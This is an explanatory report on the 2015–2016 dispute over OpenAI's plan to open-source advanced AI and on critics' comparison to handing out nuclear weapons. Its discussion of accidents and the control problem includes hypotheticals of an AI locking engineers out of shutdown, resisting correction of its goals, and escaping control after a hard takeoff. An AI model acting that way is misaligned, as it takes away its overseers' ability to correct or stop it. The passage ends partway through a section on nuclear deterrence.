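# The nuclear weapons objection to open-sourcing advanced AI, 2015–2016

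## OpenAI's 2015 plan to give advanced AI to everyone

The nuclear weapons objection to open-sourcing advanced AI is a reply critics made to OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in California, soon after its founding in December 2015. OpenAI's founders planned to publish what they built, including AI more capable than any human being. They argued that this was the safest course because, if everyone had powerful AI, the many well-meaning users would contain the few dangerous ones. The critics answered that OpenAI might as well give everyone nuclear weapons. The dispute is over whether people who want to prevent harm can keep up with people who want to cause it when both have the same tools.

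### The announcement

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to earn money for shareholders. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, directed the research. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer.

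All of them except Sutskever also gave money. The other donors were Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal; Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator; Y Combinator's research arm; Amazon's cloud computing business; and the Indian technology company Infosys. Together they committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Most of that money was never received. OpenAI (2024), in a post about its later quarrel with Musk, said the nonprofit had received in total less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce a much larger figure.

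OpenAI and its critics were arguing about machines that nobody had built, because the AI of the day was far from able to threaten the world. Deep learning, a technique in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, had recently become good at recognizing objects in pictures, translating text and transcribing speech. OpenAI called current systems "impressive but narrow". A reporter who had spent that week at the field's main technical conference wrote in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* that even toddler-level intelligence seemed well beyond existing methods. OpenAI said it was starting early because nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and by then there should be a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

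In June 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory that would build the first general AI, one that can handle any intellectual task, and use it to empower individuals. He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk answered "Agree on all", The Decoder reported. In its December announcement, OpenAI wrote that it believed AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

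The last word, "safely", appears in the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted for the Future of Life Institute the same day. MIT Technology Review also quoted it, but the copy now on OpenAI's website omits it. The word committed the founders to spreading AI as far as safety allowed, rather than as far as they could. They had already considered such a limit. Three weeks before the announcement, Altman told Musk in an email, later released by OpenAI (2024), that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

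### What "open" meant

In 2015, open-sourcing an AI system meant publishing the code and research behind it so that anyone could run it and build on it. If a laboratory published the program it used to train a translation system, a student with enough text and computers could train one too. OpenAI planned to do roughly this. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) told readers the same day to expect any advances to become public.

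OpenAI was more guarded in its legal papers. In its certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, three days before the announcement, it undertook only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate, which is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's register of charities, gives no criteria for when open-sourcing would be applicable. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI promised in its 2016 application for tax exemption to release its results regularly and its software under open source licences, while keeping ownership of its intellectual property.

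Publishing a model's weights is different from publishing its code, and much of the later debate concerns weights. A deep learning system learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its answers are good. Opening the weights means publishing those trained numbers, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. If the laboratory in the example posts the weights of its finished translator, the student can run it that afternoon without training anything. OpenAI's 2015 list of things to publish did not mention weights. But the founders talked about putting working systems in everyone's hands, and people who had only the code would still have to find the data and computing power to train one.

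Publishing research was already common among AI companies. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and that all four companies had released software platforms for machine learning. OpenAI differed in that it intended to continue sharing its work as AI systems grew more powerful, and claimed that this would make the world safer. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on whether openness in AI is desirable when he took up the question.

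OpenAI was also somewhat inconsistent about what everyone would receive. In its announcement, it wrote about distributing AI, but in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it wrote about distributing AI's *benefits* as widely and evenly as possible. A company could distribute the benefits without sharing the AI, for example by using it to design medicines and selling them cheaply. In private, the founders did expect to become less open as they came closer to building advanced AI. The safety argument requires distributing the AI itself, because people cannot defend themselves with an AI they do not have.

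### The interview with Steven Levy

The founders made that argument to the technology journalist Steven Levy in a December 2015 interview for the online magazine Backchannel. Levy spoke to Musk, Altman and Brockman, according to Elektor's *OpenAI*. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes the central exchange at length in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay responding to the announcement on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

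Musk said one school of thought favoured many AIs and another a small number, and "We think probably many is good." He also thought it was good to tie AI to the will of individual people. Altman wanted AI to be free to all, and contrasted this with "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether OpenAI's own work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". Otherwise, he said, perhaps only Google could use it. People who adapted OpenAI's work for their own purposes would not have to share the results.

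Levy then asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Dr. Evil, the would-be world conqueror of the Austin Powers comedies, stands in this debate for anyone who wants powerful AI in order to do harm. Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman replied that such people seldom get their way because "most humans are good" and together are strong enough to hold the rest in check. He thought it likely that, in the same way, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

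Musk told Levy that the "best defense against the misuse of AI" is "to empower as many people ...", which Bostrom quotes as one of the stated motives for OpenAI. Musk reasoned that when everyone has AI powers, no person or small group can have an "AI superpower".

### The distribution argument

Neither man set the reasoning out in steps. Put together from their answers, the distribution argument runs as follows:

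1. Most people are good, or at least do not want to cause catastrophic harm.
2. If developers give advanced AI to everyone, the good majority will have AI as strong as the AI of any bad actor.
3. The majority can turn that strength to protection, and so stop the bad actors.
4. If one AI is far stronger than all the others, nothing can check it, whether it malfunctions or obeys a malicious owner.

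Therefore AI is safer in many hands than in few.

Altman compared two dangers. He did not deny that some people would misuse OpenAI's work, but said that a world with many AIs would probably deal with them, while a world with one supreme AI could not deal with its failure. Pointing out that Dr. Evil can download the code therefore does not refute him. A critic has to show that the harm Dr. Evil could do with it is worse than the danger of a monopoly, or that a third arrangement is better than either. The founders' case has a gap on this last point from the beginning. Musk contrasted many AIs with a small number, but Altman warned of exactly one. Five or ten competing laboratories that kept their systems to themselves would not create the single unchecked AI that Altman feared, or give AI to everyone as the founders proposed.

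Altman said that most people are good, and few would dispute that good people outnumber bad ones. It is harder to ensure that everyone's AI is equally strong. Bostrom noted that once everybody has the same algorithms or even the same source code, users' AIs differ chiefly in computing power and data. These are unevenly distributed, which might well favour the defenders, since governments and large companies own far more computers than a lone criminal does. But the licence terms favour attackers, because a bad actor could improve OpenAI's system in secret and have something better than the public version.

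The argument depends most on its least explained step, that the greater strength of AIs in good hands would protect people from AIs in bad hands. In his answer to Levy, Altman gave no example of how this would work. He relied on a comparison with human society, where the majority does contain most criminals most of the time.

### Misuse, accident and the speed of progress

Altman named two ways in which a supreme AI could end in disaster, which this report calls misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm done by a person who deliberately uses a working AI to cause it. For example, a thief has an AI write software that empties other people's bank accounts. An accident is harm done by an AI that its user did not intend and cannot stop. For example, a company tells an AI to keep a power station running, and the AI locks out the engineers who try to shut it down. OpenAI's announcement covered both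 briefly, saying that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly".

The risk of accidents comes from the control problem, the problem of building an AI that does what its designers intend. Slate Star Codex illustrated it with Google Maps, a program with a simple task and years of testing that still occasionally directed drivers off cliffs. Google can patch a route planner, but in 2015 it was an open question whether anyone could patch an AI much smarter than its makers. Bostrom distinguished this from what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people and institutions that such an AI empowers to use it for the common good. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because an AI that obeyed perfectly would also obey Dr. Evil.

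Levy's question and Musk's maxim were both about misuse. Bostrom described how the same reasoning could be extended to accidents. If many AIs of comparable ability exist and the controls on one fail, the others, presumably still under human control, could restrain it. He thought this was a weak argument for openness. Unlike the Dr. Evil case, it also requires that the defenders' own AIs obey them.

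Both versions also assume that the AIs stay roughly level with one another, which depends on how fast progress comes. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from modest to far-beyond-human ability within days or months, too fast for others to respond. In Slate Star Codex's example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Whoever had that AI in January would be out of everyone's reach in February, while the good majority would still have AIs only as smart as cows. If progress is gradual, many people will probably own AIs of similar strength and have time to adjust them. The essay was otherwise hostile to OpenAI's plan but conceded that it made the most sense in this case.

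Musk had been among the most prominent people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI. On 3 August 2014, sixteen months before OpenAI was announced, he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reprinted this message and another from the same day, in which Musk hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Thousands of people shared the first message, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. When Musk became co-chair of a company that proposed to make advanced AI available to everyone, his critics could quote his own comparison of AI to nuclear weapons.

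## The nuclear comparison as its critics made it

In *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, Scott Alexander agreed with Musk that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and concluded that "AI probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should". Nine days later Rob May, who ran an AI company called Talla, compared OpenAI's plan to giving everyone the means to build a nuclear bomb. Alexander feared that people would lose control of their AI, whereas May's comparison was about people using it as a weapon.

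### A bomb made from car parts

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander began with H. G. Wells, whose novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described atomic bombs small enough to carry in a handbag. He imagined that some powerful people of the 1910s had taken Wells seriously and worried that the first country to get the bomb would rule the world by force. In his story, they start their own research project in 1920 and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one nation or alliance to own all of it. Their physicists look for another design and find one that anybody who understands the principles can build from the engine parts of a Model T, Ford's mass-produced car. But unless the builder gets it exactly right, the bomb usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The project's backers declare victory over atomic monopoly and send instructions to every household in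 the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

The backers stand for OpenAI's founders, and their atomic tyrant for the single supreme AI that Altman feared. Their plan prevents a monopoly, and nobody in the story attacks anybody else. The world ends because some householders are clumsy. The good intentions of the rest don't prevent this, and every well-meaning household that tries to build a bomb adds to the risk of an accident. OpenAI had argued the opposite about AI, that each additional well-meaning user made the world safer.

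Alexander stipulated that the bomb usually destroys a hemisphere when someone builds it wrongly. The rest of his essay had to show that advanced AI is like that.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought that Levy and the founders had been discussing the wrong danger. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that if Dr. Evil ever managed to use a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have the first superintelligence under control, which was more than he expected.

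Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other researchers racing to build AI. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral means no harm, but he does not worry about the danger and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and turn on the AI. Openness therefore risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

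Bostrom analyzed the same worry in 2016. Suppose that developers can build some necessary part of the control mechanism only after the rest of the AI is running, and that this takes six months. A laboratory with a year's lead can stop to do the work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken, perhaps by a less careful rival. Openness shortens leads by giving everyone the same algorithms. It also puts more teams near the front, which makes it harder for them all to agree to wait. Bostrom expected that a large enough pool would contain at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each of *n* teams independently has a probability *p* of being that reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, that is about 23% for five teams and 92% for fifty.

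Safety measures may reduce an AI's performance as well as delay its development. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could tolerate that for a while, until better methods came along or it had ensured that nobody would launch an unsafe AI. In a close race, a developer that accepted the slowdown could lose.

Openness also gives a lone researcher a better chance against a large group. In a model that Bostrom called too simple to be realistic, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher hits on any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has had that idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all the ideas with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* researchers, the rate is *rn*. If *r* = 0.1, *y* = 5 and *k* = 5, the lone researcher succeeds about 1% of the time and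 a group of ten about 97% of the time. If everyone has been publishing and only one idea is still missing, those chances become 39% and 99%. The group was about 100 times as likely to succeed as a careless lone researcher, and publishing reduces that to about 2.5 times.

The model leaves out computing power. If hardware is the limit for everyone, openness mostly helps whoever can buy the most of it. A Slate Star Codex commenter using the name Ruben made a similar point, suggesting that early superhuman AI would stay with the few who could pay for the machines and electricity. Another commenter, Nebu, replied that this was little comfort if a single running copy was enough to doom everyone.

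### Was the research open already?

Other readers thought Dr. Amoral already had what he needed. One, Murphy, wrote that anybody could subscribe to the research journals and, with half a dozen computer science graduates, rebuild much of the state of the art. Another, quiot, an academic AI researcher who knew many of the people at OpenAI, expected it to do excellent but ordinary work, such as recognizing cats and playing Atari games, in a field that already published most of its results. Alexander conceded on Slate Star Codex that Murphy had a fair point, but said he was alarmed that the people most worried about AI safety had decided to promote it by making *superintelligent* AI open source.

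That reply shifts the objection from what OpenAI was about to publish to what it had promised to publish one day. A reader called Chris suggested, as a natural compromise, that OpenAI publish for now and stop if a hard takeoff began to look likely. James Babcock, another reader, thought the founders had left themselves this option by including the word "safely", which he said had vanished from the announcement two days later. A third reader, Arndt, doubted that anyone would stop in time.

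Bostrom accepted part of the case for early openness. If dangerous AI was still far off, anything laboratories released in 2016 would have spread by the final stage of the race anyway, so releasing it would not narrow the leader's lead at that stage. He also saw a benefit to weigh against the loss of a lead, which was that outsiders who can examine a system may contribute more to its safety than to its power. Developers get constant feedback on what their AI can do, so they can fool themselves more easily about whether it is safe.

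A later post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which cites both Alexander and Bostrom, helps separate the harm of publishing from the harm of competing. It says that before OpenAI, the London laboratory DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could have taken the time to check its work if it came close to something dangerous. The post argues that OpenAI made an arms race more likely just by becoming a credible rival, and that publishing then made it easier for others to join in, perhaps with less concern for safety. If that is right, open-sourcing accounts for only part of the damage, and OpenAI would have done the rest even if it had kept everything secret.

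### Hard takeoff, in two wordings

Losing to Dr. Amoral is fatal only if his AI outgrows everyone else's before anyone can correct it. Alexander's main evidence that this could happen was evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, he wrote on Slate Star Codex, but only some tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He imagined a scale of animal intelligence with nematode worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Almost every difference that matters in practice lies at the very top of this scale. He guessed that researchers might need only a few basic principles, enough for a mind like a cow's, and could then simulate more neurons, since the birth canal doesn't limit the size of a computer's brain as it does a human's.

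A reader called Gbdub was unconvinced, and said that if size were what mattered, he would have heard more about "the Blue Whale Space Program". He also argued that human power comes less from intelligence itself than from technology built up over many generations. This is a good objection to the evolutionary evidence. People needed tens of thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to get from spears to nuclear weapons, so that history is weak evidence that a slightly better brain gains enormous power at once. The objection does not rule out a hard takeoff, because an AI could start with everything people have already written down.

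Alexander sounds more confident in one copy of his Slate Star Codex essay than in another. In the copy reposted by the Future of Life Institute, he says outright that he expects AI to race past human intelligence, that this will be dangerous, and that people who have not prepared for it will find such AI "very difficult to control". At the same point in the current blog version, he only asks what happens if progress is not slow and control is not easy.

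The Institute's repost is almost certainly the older version of the essay. An early commenter on the blog complained about the phrase "Most of the people thinking about AI risk believe", comparing it to proving the divinity of Christ by citing Bible scholars. The phrase is in the repost but no longer on the blog, so Alexander seems to have revised the essay after readers criticized it, though he did not soften it everywhere. In the repost, a hard takeoff makes OpenAI's strategy look "a lot more problematic", while on the blog the strategy "stops being useful". The runaway AI in his example has solved P = NP in one version and proved the Riemann hypothesis in the other. The blog also includes the word "potentially" in Musk's remark about nuclear weapons, as Musk wrote it, and the repost omits it. Except for the repost phrases above, quotations from the essay follow the blog's current text.

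### Whether anyone could control it

Alexander's argument also depends on the control problem being hard. He argued on Slate Star Codex that an AI clever enough to notice that its makers had given it the wrong goal would not drop the goal for that reason. He imagined aliens arriving, explaining that they had created humanity and had meant people to eat their children, and offering to install the missing gene. People would fight them, and a powerful AI might resist correction in the same way.

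One reader, Michael Watts, doubted that a superintelligence would get its instructions so wrong. When his colleagues were looking for an email subject line that many people would open, he suggested "your credit card information may have been stolen". Everyone laughed because they knew that this met the stated goal but was not what anyone wanted. Watts asked why a superintelligent AI would be worse than an office worker at recognizing this. Another reader, Butler, replied that the AI would understand perfectly well what people wanted but would not care.

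The dispute then moved to when an AI's goals must be set. A reader called Vox Imperatoris argued that programmers have to set them while the AI is still too simple to understand what they mean, and that it will keep those goals even after it can understand. TheAncientGeek answered that programmers could leave the details of a goal open, for the AI to fill in as its understanding improved. If that works, much of the control problem goes away, and Dr. Amoral might well build his AI that way too, because it would be more useful.

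A reader who signed as Daniel made the objection most relevant to openness, which was that the premise could be tested. He argued that if unexpected faults get worse as programs go from the level of a flatworm to that of a rat, everyone will have good evidence for regulating the field, and that a laboratory that publishes its results is the best place to find out. Alexander replied that the worst faults might appear only at human level. Animals evolved a desire for sex because it led them to reproduce. That worked in flatworms, rats and monkeys, and failed only when one species became clever enough to invent contraceptives, which nobody studying rats would have predicted. Another reader, Dirdle, added that finding and fixing a run of faults in simple AIs would probably make people more confident, when they ought to be more worried.

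Daniel and Alexander disagreed about whether dangerous faults show up early, in weak systems, or only in systems too strong to correct. Researchers can partly observe which is true. Openness helps more people learn about the faults if they show up early, but it gives more people access to dangerous systems if they don't.

Altman had offered a different safeguard, in which other AIs would restrain one that went wrong. Bostrom pointed out that AIs copied from the same template might all have the same flaw, and that openness makes this more likely because laboratories can reuse the same code instead of writing their own. The other AIs might also not side with humanity. Constant competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them.

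### One company as the lesser evil

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander then asked what the founders were so afraid of and considered how one company might come to dominate AI. Microsoft Windows had looked like an unbreakable monopoly until Apple and Google overtook it. Rich people might get better AI, but software costs almost nothing to copy. Governments break up companies that grow too powerful. A company could outgrow the government only if its AI improved too fast for the government to respond, and in such a hard takeoff OpenAI's plan would fail anyway. The last possibility he considered was that Google might take over the world in secret. He would have preferred constitutional government, but thought that this "doesn't even weigh on the same scale as 'human race likely destroyed'".

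His historical example was the United States, which for a time was the only country with nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki it mostly failed to exploit its advantage, the Soviet Union stole the designs, and, in his words, "things are pretty okay". This is a single case and concerns an elected government rather than a company. Whether it turned out well is also open to dispute. A commenter called Hackworth listed several occasions, including the Cuban missile crisis, when he thought the world had escaped nuclear war by luck.

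Alexander called the decision a tradeoff between risks and benefits, and it can be written as one. Let *p* be the probability that takeoff is fast and control is hard. In that case publishing raises the chance of extinction by *x*. Otherwise it lowers the chance of a monopoly by *m*. If extinction is *L* times as bad as a monopoly, publishing does more harm than good when

*p* × *x* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *m*.

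If *x* and *m* are equal and *p* is 10%, extinction has to be more than nine times as bad. For someone who thinks it is a thousand times as bad, *p* need only be about 0.1%. So Alexander could change his claim about hard takeoff from a statement to a question, and his argument would lose very little force.

The value of *L* depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom noted that a close race is easier to defend if one cares mainly about people already alive. A civilization with advanced AI might be so rich that getting some share of its wealth rather than none would matter far more to a person than getting a large share rather than a small one. A close race makes it more likely that everyone gets some. Extinction is a far greater loss if future generations are given equal weight.

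A more serious difficulty is that *x*, the extra risk from publishing, depends on how careful the laboratories would be if they kept their work secret. Near the end of his essay, Alexander reported that, from what people in the field had told him, "various teams led by various Dr. Amorals" were already rushing ahead. If Dr. Amoral runs one of the leading laboratories, secrecy protects his lead too. Publishing might then add little risk, or even reduce it by helping Dr. Good catch up. Alexander saw this possibility himself, and wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation", a gamble by Dr. Good to pull ahead with the help of academics and open-source programmers. His argument against openness is strong if the leading closed laboratories are careful, but he gave reasons to doubt that they were.

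### More good people with bombs

May was a businessman who ran Talla and invested in AI companies, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Technically Sentient with Rob May* (2017). On 26 December 2015 he asked on his blog whether the world should make it easy for everyone to build a nuclear bomb, on the theory that a few bad people with bombs are no danger so long as more good people have them. He evidently meant the question rhetorically.

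May's question is a more direct reply to the distribution argument than Alexander's story. May grants that most people are good and that everyone has equally strong tools, then asks why that would contain the bad ones. Good people with a nuclear bomb can threaten or retaliate, but they cannot use it to stop another bomb from going off. May did not spell this out, but a commenter in an online discussion of OpenAI's announcement did, writing that some attacks have no defense, and that where a defense exists it usually costs much more than the attack. For instance, someone who wants to blow up a building can pick the one with the fewest guards. The misuse version of the nuclear objection depends on this premise about offense and defense, which Bostrom later developed.

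In the rest of his post, May turned from misuse to self-improving AI. He argued that the first AI to start improving itself, even if only a few hours before any other, might build a lead that no other could ever close. If AI did not accelerate like this, OpenAI had nothing to worry about, because clever people would soon catch up with whoever was ahead. On this argument, OpenAI was either useless or dangerous. The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because when progress is gradual, rivals catch up partly by learning what the leader has done, and OpenAI was proposing to make sure that they could.

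May then gave three reasons why OpenAI made matters worse in an accelerating world. Its work might reach careless or malicious people. It would probably back the wrong technology, since researchers were pursuing many approaches to AI and the decisive one might be something everybody had ignored for years. And the leading companies were already in safe hands, because Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Larry Page of Google were too rich to have a motive for recklessness. The second reason undercuts the first, since a laboratory that backs the wrong technology gives malicious users little of use. May also claimed, without evidence, that intelligence and wisdom go together, so that AI would be safer with the cleverest 1% of people than with the cleverest 20%. He later interviewed Erik Mueller, one of the engineers behind IBM's question-answering system Watson, on the blog where *Bias Insurance in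 Artificial Intelligence* also appeared. When May asked him about the post, Mueller called the analysis "dead on".

Bostrom used the image of a button rather than a bomb, saying in April 2016 that anyone who had a button that could harm the world would not "want to give it to everyone". He was speaking to Cade Metz for the Wired article that getAbstract's *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free* summarizes. The image fits both versions of the objection, because a careless person or a malicious one could press the button. According to Metz, Bostrom's concern combined the two, because he worried that bad actors would get hold of research before anyone had made sure it was safe. Bostrom also asked how OpenAI would differ from Google or Facebook if it held research back to keep it from such people. He granted that OpenAI could make a monopoly on superintelligence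 less likely.

### What each version needs

The accident and misuse versions rest on different premises, and different evidence would refute them.

| | Accident version | Misuse version |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | A careless developer who means well | A user who wants to cause mass harm |
| What the AI does | Escapes its developer's control | Obeys its user |
| How fast AI must progress | Too fast for others to correct a mistake | At any speed, once AI makes mass harm much easier |
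| Why good people with AI do not help | They cannot stop the runaway AI, and may build another | Their AI cannot block the attack in time, or at a cost they can bear |
| What publishing changes | It removes the careful developer's lead | It gives attackers a tool they would otherwise lack |
| What would refute it | Gradual progress with mistakes that people can correct; cheap and reliable control methods; closed laboratories as careless as everyone else | Defenses that keep up with attacks; attackers who still lack materials or skill; attackers who would get equally good AI anyway |

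The two versions rest on opposite assumptions about control. A commenter on Slate Star Codex called Nathan warned against giving a really smart AI to ISIS, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria. Another commenter, Salem, replied that this was dangerous only if the AI was "friendly", meaning that it would do as ISIS wished. He argued that an AI nobody could control would be worse in the hands of the American military than with ISIS, because the military could connect it to far more powerful equipment. He concluded that the comparison with atomic weapons failed, because an AI can do only as much as the equipment attached to it allows. He also concluded that spreading AI widely was an excellent way to reduce the risk.

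HlynkaCG, another reader, also thought Alexander had pushed the comparison too far. HlynkaCG argued that even after a hard takeoff, an AI would need time to acquire machines and resources, and that the real danger was somebody building one without anyone noticing. The more people understood AI, the better the chance that one of them would recognize the threat and find a defense. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that Dr. Amoral would not need much persuading to connect his AI to the internet, since by definition he did not think it was dangerous. HlynkaCG also thought openness would help against misuse, because an AI belonging to ISIS would be much less frightening if everyone ISIS might attack could build one too. Altman had made the same argument, and neither he nor HlynkaCG explained how the defenders' AI would stop the attack.

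## Where AI resembles a nuclear weapon and where it does not

Giving everyone a nuclear weapon would be disastrous because four conditions hold together. A single use can be catastrophic, the weapon is easy to get, nobody has an adequate defense, and the threat of retaliation does not deter everyone who might use it. If any one of these conditions were missing, the danger would be much smaller. If each use did limited harm, people could recover and learn from it, as they do from ordinary crime. If only a few people could get the weapon, the rest could watch them. A good defense would stop most attacks, and a reliable threat of retaliation would deter them.

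Real nuclear weapons have only two of the four features. They are catastrophic and very hard to defend against, but they are difficult to make, and the threat of retaliation has so far deterred the governments that own them. The bomb in Alexander's story, which anyone can build from car parts, has all four features.

| | Real nuclear weapons | Alexander's bomb | Advanced AI given to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
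| One use can be catastrophic | Yes, for a city or more | Yes, for a hemisphere | For some uses, if the AI is capable enough |
| Access is cheap | No | Yes | Copying is cheap; running it may not be |
| No adequate defense | Largely true | True | Depends on the kind of attack |
| Retaliation does not deter | It has deterred governments so far | True, since the explosions are accidents | Probably true of some individuals |

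### Scarce material and cheap instructions

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and very few people can get either. The 2025 AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes the international system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as essentially an export cartel for these materials. Producing them takes large plants, which other governments can often find and sometimes bomb. Israel attacked nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025.

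Knowledge is much less useful without fissile material. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official at the US State Department, estimated how much time other countries would save in building a bomb if the United States told them enough about atomic energy to judge a plan for international control. A country already equipped to build a bomb within five years might save as much as one year, while a country working more slowly would save no appreciable time. The estimate appears in the covering letter to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946). This first disclosure would have left out the bomb's design, but the estimate still gives some idea of how little information alone would have helped.

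"Open-sourcing nukes" can therefore mean publishing plans for a bomb or handing out finished bombs. Plans for a real bomb would help a government that had enriched uranium but do almost nothing for a household, while finished bombs would arm the household too. In Alexander's story, publishing the plans has the same effect as handing out bombs, because his bomb needs no uranium and anyone with the instructions can make it.

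The history of real bombs neither confirms nor refutes him, because scarce material kept the number of owners very small during the decades without nuclear war. Those decades do not show whether humanity would survive a bomb that everyone could build.

AI is closer in cost to Alexander's bomb than to a real one. AI Frontiers points out that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places. AI's nearest equivalent to uranium is computing power, which a laboratory does not give away when it publishes code. If the laboratory also publishes the trained weights, others need much less computing power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports that, according to one of them, releasing trained weights has no direct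 nuclear parallel.

### How much harm one use can do

As AI Frontiers emphasizes, AI is not itself a weapon, and most people who use it harm nobody. It also argues that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even one crude bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It suggests that nuclear winter, the slow climatic aftermath of a nuclear war, is a closer match, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking produced some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race.

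These differences are real, but the nuclear objection can still hold. It requires only that at least one use of advanced AI would kill a great many people before anyone could prevent it. The harm need not be sudden, since a disease that spreads over two months is catastrophic if a vaccine takes six. Even if AI improves gradually, it may at some point become good enough to help with mass killing.

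AI Frontiers adds that training more physicists also makes it easier for countries to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. That is a fair reply if AI gives its users only modest help. But a physicist takes years to train, cannot be copied, and usually works among colleagues who might notice a bomb project. The reply weakens as AI comes closer to doing the physicist's whole job. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting, all-or-nothing advantage, though it calls the concept "ambiguous and unproven". OpenAI's founders and their critics were arguing about superintelligence.

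### Deterrence without defense

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate military defense against atomic weapons. Barnard and colleagues found that experts accepted this almost without reservation, though they did not rule out one in the distant future. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A defender of OpenAI's plan can reasonably ask why advanced AI should turn out worse, even if it too allows attacks that nobody can block.

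The usual explanation for the nuclear peace is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) distinguished deterrence from defense, which makes an attack fail. He wrote that "purely deterrent forces provide no defence", meaning that a country relying on them can make an attacker regret the attack but cannot stop it.

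He argues that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter an attack, because the damage would be so great. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Destroying 90% would be a triumph in a conventional war, but the remaining nuclear missiles could destroy cities. A major attack on the ten largest Soviet cities would have hit a quarter of the country's industry and a quarter of its urban population, so China could deter the Soviet Union as long as it seemed that it might be able to reach them.

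Deterrence of this kind has three main conditions.

The first is attribution, meaning that the victim has to know whom to punish. Waltz argued that a government that set off a bomb anonymously could never be sure of remaining unidentified. When only a few countries have the bomb, the list of suspects is short. He thought a nuclear-armed Libya would even have to watch its rhetoric, in case the victim of someone else's anonymous attack blamed Libya.

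The attacker must also have something to lose. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and Waltz doubted that any government would risk losses on that scale, because "rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule."

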